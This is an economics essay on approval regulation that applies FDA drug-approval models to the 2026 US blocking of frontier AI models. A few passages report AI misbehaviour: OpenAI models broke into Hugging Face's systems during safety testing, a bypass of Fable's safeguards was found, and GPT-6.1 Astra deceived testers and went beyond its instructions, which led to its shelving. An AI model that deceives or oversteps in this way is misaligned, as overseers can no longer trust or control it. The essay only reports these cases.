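Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes 80 per cent of the time and earns $5 billion if approved, while a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time and earns $30 billion if approved. Before testing costs, the safe model is worth $4 billion on average (0.8 × 5) and the dangerous one $6 billion (0.2 × 30). A test that costs less than $4 billion keeps out neither model. One that costs between $4 billion and $6 billion keeps out only the safe model, and one that costs more than $6 billion keeps out both, so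 no test cost keeps out only the dangerous model.

This is also an inference from the C/R rule. A test cost can deter the developer of the dangerous model without deterring the developer of the safe one only if the safe model's proportional advantage in passing is greater than the dangerous model's proportional advantage in profit. Here the dangerous model earns six times as much, but the safe one is only four times as likely to pass. For the cost to deter the dangerous model's developer first, the test would have to cut that model's chance of passing to below about 13 per cent.

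OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why the case is plausible. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (Lü, 2026) describes it as the company's largest training project so far and its first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. With suitable tools and permissions, it can find unknown software flaws and devise new attacks on well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also sells cybersecurity products, which Forlini lists among the company's main areas of growth.

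Astra is only one model, though, and a model that can do harm is not necessarily too dangerous to release. OpenAI first gave it to trusted cybersecurity organisations and restricted advanced tasks. Lü also reports that Astra stayed within safety limits more readily than its predecessor, although its reasoning was harder to monitor. More capable models may therefore be more profitable without being more dangerous in every way.

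One reply is that accidents also hurt the developer. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and estimated that new safety monitoring would require about 20 per cent more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute had to monitor a tenth of it at that rate, it would pay an extra $200 million a quarter, several times the estimate for testing. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

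Expected losses from accidents reduce the dangerous model's value to the developer. In the example, these losses would have to exceed $10 billion for a test cost to keep out the dangerous model but not the safe one, since 0.2 × (30 − 10) is $4 billion, the same as for the safe model. An ordinary accident might not cost the developer that much. A catastrophe could cost society far more, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. The reply is therefore weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of approval regulation.

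A failure penalty can work here where a test cost cannot, because the dangerous model fails four times as often as the safe one. If testing were free, a penalty of $7.5 billion would cancel the dangerous model's expected gain (0.8 × $7.5 billion = $6 billion) and still leave the safe model worth $2.5 billion ($4 billion − 0.2 × $7.5 billion). But $7.5 billion is nearly two months of OpenAI's revenue, and a legislature might well hesitate to take that much from a company whose model had harmed nobody.

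### Whether high test costs favour large firms

One objection to raising the cost of failure or of testing is that only large companies can afford it. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made this argument in 2023 in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They expected companies that help design the rules to benefit from raising their rivals' costs. They also thought a new AI agency would most likely favour today's leading developers over alternatives such as open-source models.

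*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same point in response to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The essay argues that large firms can hire lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delay, whereas start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. The AI Now Institute, which is much more supportive of approval before sale, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition.

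The C/R rule supports the objection, because whether a fixed test cost deters a developer can depend more on the size of its market than on the safety of its model. A start-up with a safe model can be in the same position as a firm with a good drug for a rare disease. If the model would earn $60 million and has an 80 per cent chance of passing, its expected revenue is $48 million, which is less than the cost of a $50 million test. A large company with a dangerous model and a $10 billion market would still expect to gain $450 million from taking the same test if the false-pass rate were 5 per cent.

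Defenders of testing reply that it costs little compared with a frontier developer's other spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with the strictest rules then proposed in Europe at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate covers compliance with the EU's AI Act rather than testing that lets a regulator block a model. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls AI compliance cost estimates in general notoriously unreliable.

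Even if the figures are right, this reply is incompatible with relying on the cost of testing to screen out dangerous models. Tests too cheap to keep out a serious competitor are also too cheap to deter the developer of a dangerous model.

A testing requirement could exempt small developers. Illinois will require yearly outside audits only of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit costing $5 million would take less than 1 per cent of such a company's revenue. There is no experience with the rule yet, because it takes effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it requires an audit without giving the regulator a veto.

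A small company exempt from testing may still have a dangerous model. Cottier observes that once a capability exists at the frontier, it soon becomes much cheaper to use, and Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A revenue threshold set today might therefore exempt models that are more capable each year.

A penalty proportional to expected profit would be easier on small developers than a flat one. At a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, a penalty of about 5.3 per cent of R is enough even if testing costs nothing. The start-up with the $60 million model would risk $3.2 million, and if its test cost $5 million instead of $50 million, it could expect to earn about $42 million. However, the regulator would have to estimate R in advance and could not rely on current revenue, because a start-up with few customers might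 have a model worth billions.

It is unclear from drug regulation how much testing costs would reduce competition among AI developers. Drug trials cost far more than any published estimate for testing an AI model, yet early-stage companies sponsored many of the cancer drugs that Guedj and Scharfstein followed. Outside investors paid for trials in return for a share of the profits. They could do the same for AI start-ups, but not for university laboratories or open-source developers that give their models away, because these developers would earn no profit from approval.

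## Whether the regulator can commit to its approval standard

The C/R rule works only if the regulator keeps to its announced standard, but the rule itself gives the regulator a reason to depart from it. In the earlier example, a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $100 million, and only firms with effective drugs run trials. One in five effective drugs fails the trial anyway. If the regulator knows that only effective drugs are tested, it knows that the failed drugs work and would like to approve them. But if firms expected this, a firm with an ineffective drug could spend $10 million on a trial and be sure of an approval worth $100 million, so the rule would no longer deter such firms.

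A regulator can also be tempted to be too strict. Once a firm has paid for the evidence the regulator asked for, the regulator may prefer to ask for more. Economists who study approval over time have mostly worked on this temptation, starting from a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the 1940s.

### Wald's problem, with the work divided

Wald considered one person who pays for the research and also makes the decision. Each result makes that person more or less confident that the product is good. More research is worth its cost only while it might change the decision, so the best policy sets two bounds on confidence. The person rejects the product if their confidence falls below the lower bound, approves it if their confidence rises above the upper bound, and otherwise keeps testing.

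Henry and Ottaviani divide these tasks between the firm and the regulator. The firm pays for the research and earns a fixed profit if the regulator approves, whether the product is good or bad. The regulator pays nothing for research and cares only about quality. Unlike in Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm has no private knowledge, and both sides see every result. The firm always controls the lower bound, because it can stop paying for research. The upper bound depends on what the regulator can commit to.

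Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 2 from approving a bad one. If q is its belief that the product is good, it is just willing to approve when

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 = 0, or q = 2/3.

The table shows solutions to Henry and Ottaviani's equations for an invented case. Of 100 products, 40 are good. Approval earns the firm 0.5, research costs it 0.1 a year, and both the firm and the regulator discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A year of research on a good product typically multiplies the odds that it is good by 2.5. The first column shows what a single person would do if they paid for the research, made the decision and counted both sides' gains.

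| | One decision-maker | One request only | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which the product is approved | 84% | 67% | 95% | 86% |
| Belief at which research stops | 11% | 13% | 34% | 23% |
| Bad products approved (Type I errors) | 6 | 17 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Good products lost (Type II errors) | 7 | 7 | 31 | 16 |
| Regulator's gain | – | 0 | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| Firm's gain | – | 15.9 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
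| Total gain | 21.4 | 15.9 | 6.9 | 18.2 |

In the weakest regime, the firm makes a single request, which the regulator can only approve or reject. The regulator therefore approves at 67 per cent, and the firm stops its research as soon as belief reaches that level. The regulator gains nothing, because 17 bad approvals at a loss of 2 each cancel out 33 good ones. Henry and Ottaviani compare this regime to the United States in the early twentieth century, when companies chose when to launch a drug and doctors and patients decided whether to use it.

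The 1938 drug law brought the country closer to the second regime, in which the regulator can also answer "not yet". When the regulator is 67 per cent sure that a product is good, it expects no net benefit from approving it. It loses nothing by waiting, and more evidence might help, so it waits until it is 95 per cent sure. The firm sees how much more evidence it needs and gives up much sooner after bad results, and 31 of the 40 good products never reach the market. If the initial belief were 30 per cent instead of 40, the firm would not start.

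The 95 per cent standard is higher than is best even for the regulator. Lowering it slightly would do the regulator almost no harm, because at 95 per cent it is nearly indifferent between approving and waiting. The regulator would benefit because the firm would persist longer with products that start poorly, some of which are good. But this works only if the firm believes in the lower standard while it is still deciding whether to continue. Once the belief that a product is good reaches 86 per cent, the firm has already done the research, and the regulator would rather wait for 95.

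A regulator that can commit avoids this problem by promising in advance to approve at 86 per cent. Henry and Ottaviani prove that neither side is ever worse off with commitment than without it. They link this regime to the 1962 amendments, after which the FDA could set standards for each stage of testing before it began.

### When a weaker regulator does better

If research were free and nobody minded waiting, a committed regulator would learn the truth about every product and make no errors, while a regulator in the one-request regime would still approve bad products. When research is costly, the one-request regime can do better. If research in the example cost 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, the total gain would be 6.0 with a single request and 5.1 with commitment. Without commitment, the firm would do no research.

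The reversal has two causes. The firm ignores the benefit of its research to patients, so it always gives up too early, and a higher standard makes it give up even earlier. The regulator ignores the cost of research and the firm's profit. If that profit is included, approval breaks even at a belief of 50 per cent rather than 67. When research is expensive, even the lowest standard the regulator would accept is stricter than the one that maximises total welfare.

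This argument is about total gains, and most of it depends on counting the firm's profit. The regulator gains nothing from the single-request regime, whatever research costs, so someone who cared only about patients would never choose it. The model also leaves out firms that know their product is bad, the firms the C/R rule exists to deter.

The conclusion changes again if the regulator counts the cost of research. Henry and Ottaviani find that when a high price makes firms too eager to run trials, such a regulator should commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, and should block research on unpromising products altogether. The FDA can similarly stop a company from starting trials in people. Of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, it put 8.9 per cent on hold and later let about half of those go ahead.

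### A standard that falls after bad news

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator commits to one fixed standard. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, asks which rule the regulator should commit to if it can choose any rule, given that the firm can quit at any time.

In the table, the committed regulator approves when belief reaches 86 per cent, and the firm quits when it falls to 23 per cent. The regulator gets nothing if the firm quits. If it instead lowered its standard to 80 per cent at that moment, the firm would continue until belief fell to about 19 per cent, and the product would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent first. The regulator gains from any approval above 67 per cent, so it would do better by lowering the standard than by letting the firm quit.

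McClellan proves that the best rule repeats this step continuously. The standard stays fixed until the firm is about to quit. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the firm going. The regulator never raises the standard, even if the results improve, and lets the firm quit if the evidence gets bad enough. The regulator needs to know only the current evidence and its lowest point so far to apply the rule.

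Because the standard falls, products approved after a long and discouraging series of tests should turn out to be mistakes more often than those approved quickly. But the falling standard does not help the committed regulator when research is very costly because, as Henry and Ottaviani point out, it never falls below the regulator's break-even belief, which is already the standard in the single-request regime.

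McClellan shows that, if the firm has no private information, the same outcome can arise in equilibrium without a binding promise from the regulator, even though one might expect the regulator to go back on its word when the results recover.

### A fast track that can expire

Private information makes commitment more important. Suppose some firms start out confident in their product and others do not. The regulator would like to approve the confident firms' products sooner, but if it offered a lower standard to any firm that said it was confident, every firm would say so.

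McClellan's solution is a fast track. A firm that says it is confident starts with a low standard, but if its evidence falls to a set failure point, the standard jumps up. The firm may continue testing, and the standard then gradually comes down.

This works because a firm that exaggerates is more likely to hit the failure point and lose the fast track. In an invented example, a firm wins approval if the evidence multiplies the odds that its product is good by four, but loses the fast track if the evidence first halves them. A firm that is 80 per cent sure of its product would put its chance of losing the fast track at 51 per cent, while one that is only 20 per cent sure would put it at 77 per cent. The penalty therefore falls mostly on firms that overstated their confidence, although the regulator also loses when it must impose a higher standard on an honest firm.

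When the firm has private information, a higher research cost can also make the regulator better off, because it discourages firms from exaggerating, much as a test cost keeps out weak products under the C/R rule. In the simpler model, where the firm has no private information, a higher research cost always makes the regulator worse off.

In this version, to stop less confident firms from asking for the fast track, the regulator may have to offer them a standard so low that it would rather refuse approval when a firm meets it. McClellan says the regulator must then be able to commit to that standard.

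### How well this describes the FDA

McClellan sees the falling standard in the FDA's willingness to let a company run another trial after one fails. If the second trial has the same pass mark as the first, the company can win approval with weaker overall evidence. For example, a successful first trial might raise the belief that the drug works from 40 to 86 per cent, while a failed one might lower it to 23 per cent. An equally strong success in a second trial would then raise it only to 73 per cent.

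A second example is Alzheimer's disease. After a long series of failed trials, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for success, and news reports described the change as encouragement to keep investing. McClellan acknowledges that these failures involved many drugs, whereas the model follows a single product.

The fast track also has real counterparts in the FDA's Fast Track programme, introduced in 1988, and Accelerated Approval, introduced in 1992. Both require less evidence at first, and a drug can lose its place if later trial results are disappointing. But Accelerated Approval matches the model only loosely. In the model, a firm loses the fast track before it has sold anything and goes back to testing. Under Accelerated Approval, the drug is already on sale during the decisive trial, so if the trial fails, the agency has to take the drug away from patients and from a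 company that is earning money from it.

These examples show that the FDA adjusts its standards in the direction the theory recommends. But a lower standard is useful as an incentive only if companies know the rule in advance, and the examples do not show that they did.

### What might hold a regulator to its word

The usual answer is that the regulator can commit because it deals with firms repeatedly. McClellan argues that the FDA reviews so many drugs that if it broke its word on one, it would lose the benefits of being believed on all the others. If it demanded more evidence than it had promised to accept, companies would expect the same next time and do less research.

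This argument does more to rule out unexpected strictness than unexpected leniency. A company that wins approval on weak evidence has no reason to complain. The harm comes later, when other companies conclude that their own weak products are worth submitting.

The regulator's reputation for safety matters more as a check on leniency. Carpenter assumes that the FDA protects this reputation because it brings public support, wins the agency more discretion, shields it from political attack and helps it recruit staff. The agency's refusal to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, helped it gain wider powers in 1962. An approval that goes wrong damages this reputation and is hard to reverse. But concern for its reputation also makes the agency want to wait, which adds to the temptation to ask for more evidence than it said it would require. A reputation for caution can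 make the agency's refusals credible while making its promises of early approval less credible.

Companies need to stay in good standing with the regulator for their next approval. This gives them a reason to accept a refusal quietly, which also makes it easier for the regulator to keep to its standard.

In Carpenter's model, the main pressure against delay comes from patients. When people with a disease are well organised, delay harms the agency politically, so it decides faster on the first drugs for that disease. Later drugs wait longer, even if they are better, because patients already have something to take. The pressure is therefore greatest when a disease has many organised patients and no good treatment.

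### Aducanumab

Alzheimer's disease fits that description. Biogen started two late-stage trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee judged them unlikely to succeed. According to Pharmacy Times (2025), further analysis found that patients on the high dose did better in one trial, but it found no significant benefit in the other, which had the same design.

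*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, gives the fullest account of what followed, based on more than 500,000 pages of documents. FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. In November 2020, no member of the agency's outside advisory committee voted to recommend approval, and some FDA statisticians thought the data were inconsistent.

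For nine months the FDA considered Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab for traditional approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. An internal expert council responded unfavourably on 7 April 2021. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen it would consider the drug for accelerated approval, which can rest on an indirect measure of benefit. It approved the drug that June because it reduces amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only in patients at an early stage of the disease.

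The FDA told ABC News that it had approved aducanumab based on its scientific evaluation of the data. The agency's internal review found its contacts with Biogen, the drug's maker, appropriate, though unusually extensive. Aducanumab is no longer on the market.

HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review of 24 accelerated approvals by the US health department's inspector general, found problems with three of them, including aducanumab. In two of the three, according to AJMC (2025), FDA leaders had raised the possibility that the company would lose its funding and stop research on a disease with no viable treatment. At first sight, this fits McClellan's model, in which the regulator lowers its standard for the same reason.

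But in the model, the regulator lowers the standard to get more testing before it decides. In this case, the regulator changed the kind of evidence it required after the trials had ended, and approved the drug without another trial. Other companies could reasonably infer that the standard is negotiable when patients are desperate. Biogen estimated in its own documents that the drug's revenue could peak at $18 billion a year. Bates and colleagues' figures imply that even a placebo is worth testing if the regulator accepts one success in two trials and approval would bring at least $1 billion in profit.

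One case does not show that the FDA cannot commit. The inspector general had no such concerns about the other 21 drugs, and BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the review found no malfeasance or systemic problems. Still, the FDA disagreed with a recommendation that would have limited its discretion. The inspector general had recommended that it define in advance which applications must go to its council on accelerated approval, and closed the recommendation in May 2026 without the FDA having adopted it.

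### Spreading out the tests after approval

A regulator that approves a drug early relies on the company to finish testing it, which can take longer than planned. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that two of the three drugs whose approvals concerned it have left the market, and that the trial meant to confirm the third drug's benefit has been delayed. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, explain how a company can use the timing and design of such trials to keep a drug on the market.

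In their model, news about a drug's risks arrives from outside while the company decides what further tests to run. The company must disclose the results but can choose tests that reveal little. The regulator decides when to recall the drug, and wants to do so sooner than the company would like. Neither side can commit to what it will do later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator would recall a drug if it thought the chance of serious harm was above 40 per cent, and that patient reports have raised its estimate to 50. Without a test, the regulator recalls the drug. A fully informative test would keep it on the market half the time. But the company can do better with a test that proves the drug harmful one time in six and otherwise lowers the estimate to exactly 40 per cent (1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 40 = 50). The drug then stays on the market five times out of six. If more bad news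 arrives, the company runs another such test.

Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" information. On average, the regulator does no better than if it had recalled the drug at once, because at 40 per cent it is indifferent between recalling the drug and leaving it on sale.

The outcome is better when the company and the regulator disagree less. If the company would also want to withdraw a drug that proved very dangerous, for instance because continued sales would lose it money, the regulator can expect it to run a decisive test once the warning signs are strong enough, so waiting for that test is worthwhile. A company whose interests differ more from the regulator's would like to promise a decisive test later in exchange for time now, but the regulator has no reason to believe the promise. Orlov and colleagues suggest that the company can make it credible by handing the trial to an outside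 research organisation. They predict that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but will come later. Their evidence from recalls is anecdotal.

A regulator that could commit could simply announce that it will recall the drug unless the company produces a fully informative test by a fixed date, although this goes beyond the model. In the example, the company would run the test, because it would prefer an even chance of keeping the drug on the market to a certain recall. But if the company had only a less informative test by the deadline, and that test brought the estimate down to 40 per cent, the regulator would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, and patients who rely on the drug would be asking the regulator not to.

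## Whether a refusal to approve a frontier model would be believed

A drug company knows which agency will judge its product and roughly what evidence the agency wants. At the end of 2026, developers of frontier AI know this only in China. The US government has held back particular models without a law setting up an approval process, and most other governments can only demand information or test a model with the developer's consent.

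| | Before public release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Safety assessment and registration | Yes, by refusing registration |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary access for the government | In practice, through export controls |
| European Union | Documentation, plus risk assessment for the most capable models | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
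| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | No |
| California | Published safety framework and report | No |

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a safety assessment and register the service before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice, the authorities test the service themselves, and the company waits until they accept the registration. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to everyone at the end of August 2023, after the government had cleared it. A technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks, one of which requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 services.

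China's rules combine required testing with a veto, as in Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. But the tests mostly concern political and other forbidden content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can make developers wait for permission, but much weaker evidence that a veto keeps dangerous capabilities off the market.

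The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable models and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but developers do not need its permission to release a model. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, but they may release the model whatever the report contains.

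### The American events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The White House planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the final version cut the government's proposed review from 90 days to 30.

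President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

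Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from supplying two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Fable was already on public sale, so this was a recall as well as a block on future sales.

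Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the technique revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release.

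On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos to certain trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had made four commitments to the government, including wider access to its models before release, according to GovCon Wire. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company did not keep them. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

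### Licensing without a published standard

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that none of the government's steps created a licensing regime alone, but together they let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner considers OpenAI's cooperation voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

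People with very different politics agree that the arrangement amounts to preapproval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, describes its author's earlier prediction that the order would work as involuntary preapproval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Cato thinks it may be worse than an open one, because the FDA at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks and follow a known procedure. It complains that nobody outside the government knows what made the two companies' models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough.

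The administration finished its framework for voluntary review at the start of August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 relevant records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could get a covered model before release.

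"Licensing" is a fair description of the government's power, at least over the American companies it has dealt with so far. "An FDA for AI" is less accurate because, as far as outsiders can tell, no developer has to run a particular test and no result guarantees release. Even the classified benchmark in the June order is only used to identify which models the government wants to examine, not to decide whether they pass.

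Developers may know more than the public, since the order called for a framework designed with them and lets officials share test results. Deterrence requires only that the developer know the standard. But if the regulator changes a secret standard, or waives it for a favoured company, other developers may never find out. The regulator then cannot build a reputation for keeping its word, which commitment usually depends on.

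### What an unannounced standard should do to testing

The models in the earlier sections allow some predictions about developers who do not know the standard. These predictions are inferences from the theory, not findings about what developers did after June.

First, developers are likely to take more chances with weak models. If approval is worth $10 billion and testing costs $50 million, a known false-pass rate of 0.5 per cent would be just low enough to deter them. But if a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the real standard is much looser and passes half of all weak models, the average chance of passing rises to 5.45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50). The developer can then expect to gain $495 million after paying for testing. The small chance of leniency outweighs the large chance of strictness because approval is worth 200 times the cost of testing.

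Second, large developers should run almost any test that officials might care about. If approval is worth $10 billion, a $5 million test pays for itself by raising the chance of approval by 0.05 percentage points. For a start-up whose model would earn $60 million, the same test would have to raise the chance by more than 8 points, so the start-up has to know which tests count. Keeping that secret therefore favours companies that can afford to guess or have contacts in Washington who will tell them.

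Third, developers will probably be less willing to share bad news. Suppose a $1 million search for flaws has a 20 per cent chance of finding a weakness common to all current models. Under a published standard that tolerates such weaknesses, the search costs the developer only the $1 million. But if finding the weakness would create a 5 per cent chance of officials blocking the model, at a loss of $10 billion, the search also carries an expected loss of $100 million (0.2 × 0.05 × $10 billion).

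Avoiding the search for a model's weaknesses protects a developer poorly, though, if somebody else will look for them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June action to a report from Amazon, which had apparently found a way round Fable's safeguards. A developer that expects outsiders to test its model has reason to search hard before launch but keep the results to itself. Anthropic says that it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If that did not protect it, other companies may conclude that early cooperation gives them little protection.

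A regulator has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to answer them. It can still publish what it is testing for and what happens to a model that fails.

### Whether a refusal would last

The June letter showed that American regulators were willing to take a model with hundreds of millions of users off the market in an evening. Developers still cannot know whether a refusal would last or whether it would depend on the evidence.

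A refusal that officials later reverse is, for the developer, a late approval. If a weak model passes its test with probability α, and officials reverse a refusal with probability b, its chance of reaching the market is

α + (1 − α)b.

With the same test cost and profit as before, this total cannot exceed 0.5 per cent, so even a perfect test would not deter the developer unless the developer was at least 99.5 per cent sure that a refusal would hold. A penalty for failing loosens this limit, but the penalty must be larger if refusals can be reversed. At a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, a 10 per cent chance that officials reverse a refusal and return the money raises the necessary penalty from $474 million to about $1.6 billion. Making the developer wait for the reversal adds little deterrence, since a 19-day interruption would cost about $0.5 billion of a year's $10 billion profit.

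Governments sometimes back down. In March 2024 India's technology ministry told companies to get its permission before releasing under-tested AI models, then dropped the demand within about two weeks. The reversal on Fable after 19 days is harder to interpret. Anthropic accepted new conditions, and Cato notes that the model came back with tighter safeguards, so the government may have got what it wanted. It may also have found the disruption too great.

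A frontier model's economic value gives its developer, customers and investors a reason to press for release. Its military value need not prevent a refusal, because the government can block public release and still use the model itself. Under the June order, hospitals, banks and utilities would get covered models to defend their systems. Officials should find it easier to maintain a policy of release to selected partners than an outright ban.

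Competition from China is the most common argument against refusing approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would do 10 units of harm and bring American companies and their customers 4 units of benefit. A government that counts both should refuse. But if a Chinese open model, which anyone can download, would cause 70 per cent of the same harm anyway, refusal prevents only 3 units of harm and still gives up 4 units of benefit. Developers know this, so every capable foreign release makes an American refusal less believable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, and quotes a lobbyist saying that it was never the right tool for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen.

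But rivalry can also support a refusal. Officials who fear that a rival will use or copy an American model have a reason to keep it from foreigners, and export-control law lets them do so. In June, restricting foreigners' access was enough to remove the models from the American market too.

Frontier developers are easy to watch because there are few of them, but this also means the regulator makes few decisions from which others can learn how it tends to decide. The FDA has a long record of decisions on many companies' drugs. An AI regulator might judge a handful of important models a year, all from companies that can appeal directly to the White House.

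Frequent releases partly make up for this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, within the same month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Like a drug company, a developer that will soon seek approval for another product has good reason not to fight over the current one. Having one model refused also hurts the developer less if a successor is only weeks away.

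Expertise should make a regulator's refusals easier to defend, and the US government has some. The James Madison Institute, which opposes a regulatory choke point, points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. But Anthropic says the government gave only verbal evidence for its most drastic decision so far. An agency that had published its test results would have been harder to accuse of acting arbitrarily.

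A regulator with no clear mandate should worry that the courts could overturn a refusal. Just Security argued that judges would quickly stop any attempt to require permits under the June order, because Congress has not authorised such permits. Export controls avoid much of this problem because Congress has passed a law for them that exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Developers could still bring constitutional claims. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) count as speech, but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open models.

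Where American law lets officials license speech, it generally calls for clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. A regulator also needs the first two if developers are to know which models it will refuse, though legal safeguards are often described as obstacles to a veto. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. Conner also wants Congress to consider a power to override such decisions. That would guard against abuse, but it would give a company whose model was refused another body to lobby.

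The biggest weakness of the present arrangement is that a refusal may have little to do with the model. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Transformer could not tell whether safety or hostility lay behind the June letter. Suppose officials block 30 per cent of all models for political reasons. Every developer would believe the threat of a veto, but good and weak models would have the same 70 per cent chance of release, so the developer of a weak model would have no more reason to withdraw it than the developer of a good one. Developers would do better to spend money on staying in favour with officials than on testing.

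### GPT-6.1 Astra

If the veto works as the theory predicts, firms should withdraw some models before the government judges them. One prominent candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking back for instructions. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so it would have had buyers.

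This looks a lot like a drug company dropping a weak drug after a bad trial. The developer tested the model, learned something outsiders did not know, and cancelled a launch planned for only weeks later. The timing also fits the veto explanation, since OpenAI had accepted a restricted launch for GPT-5.6 in June and the government had finished its framework two months before the cancellation.

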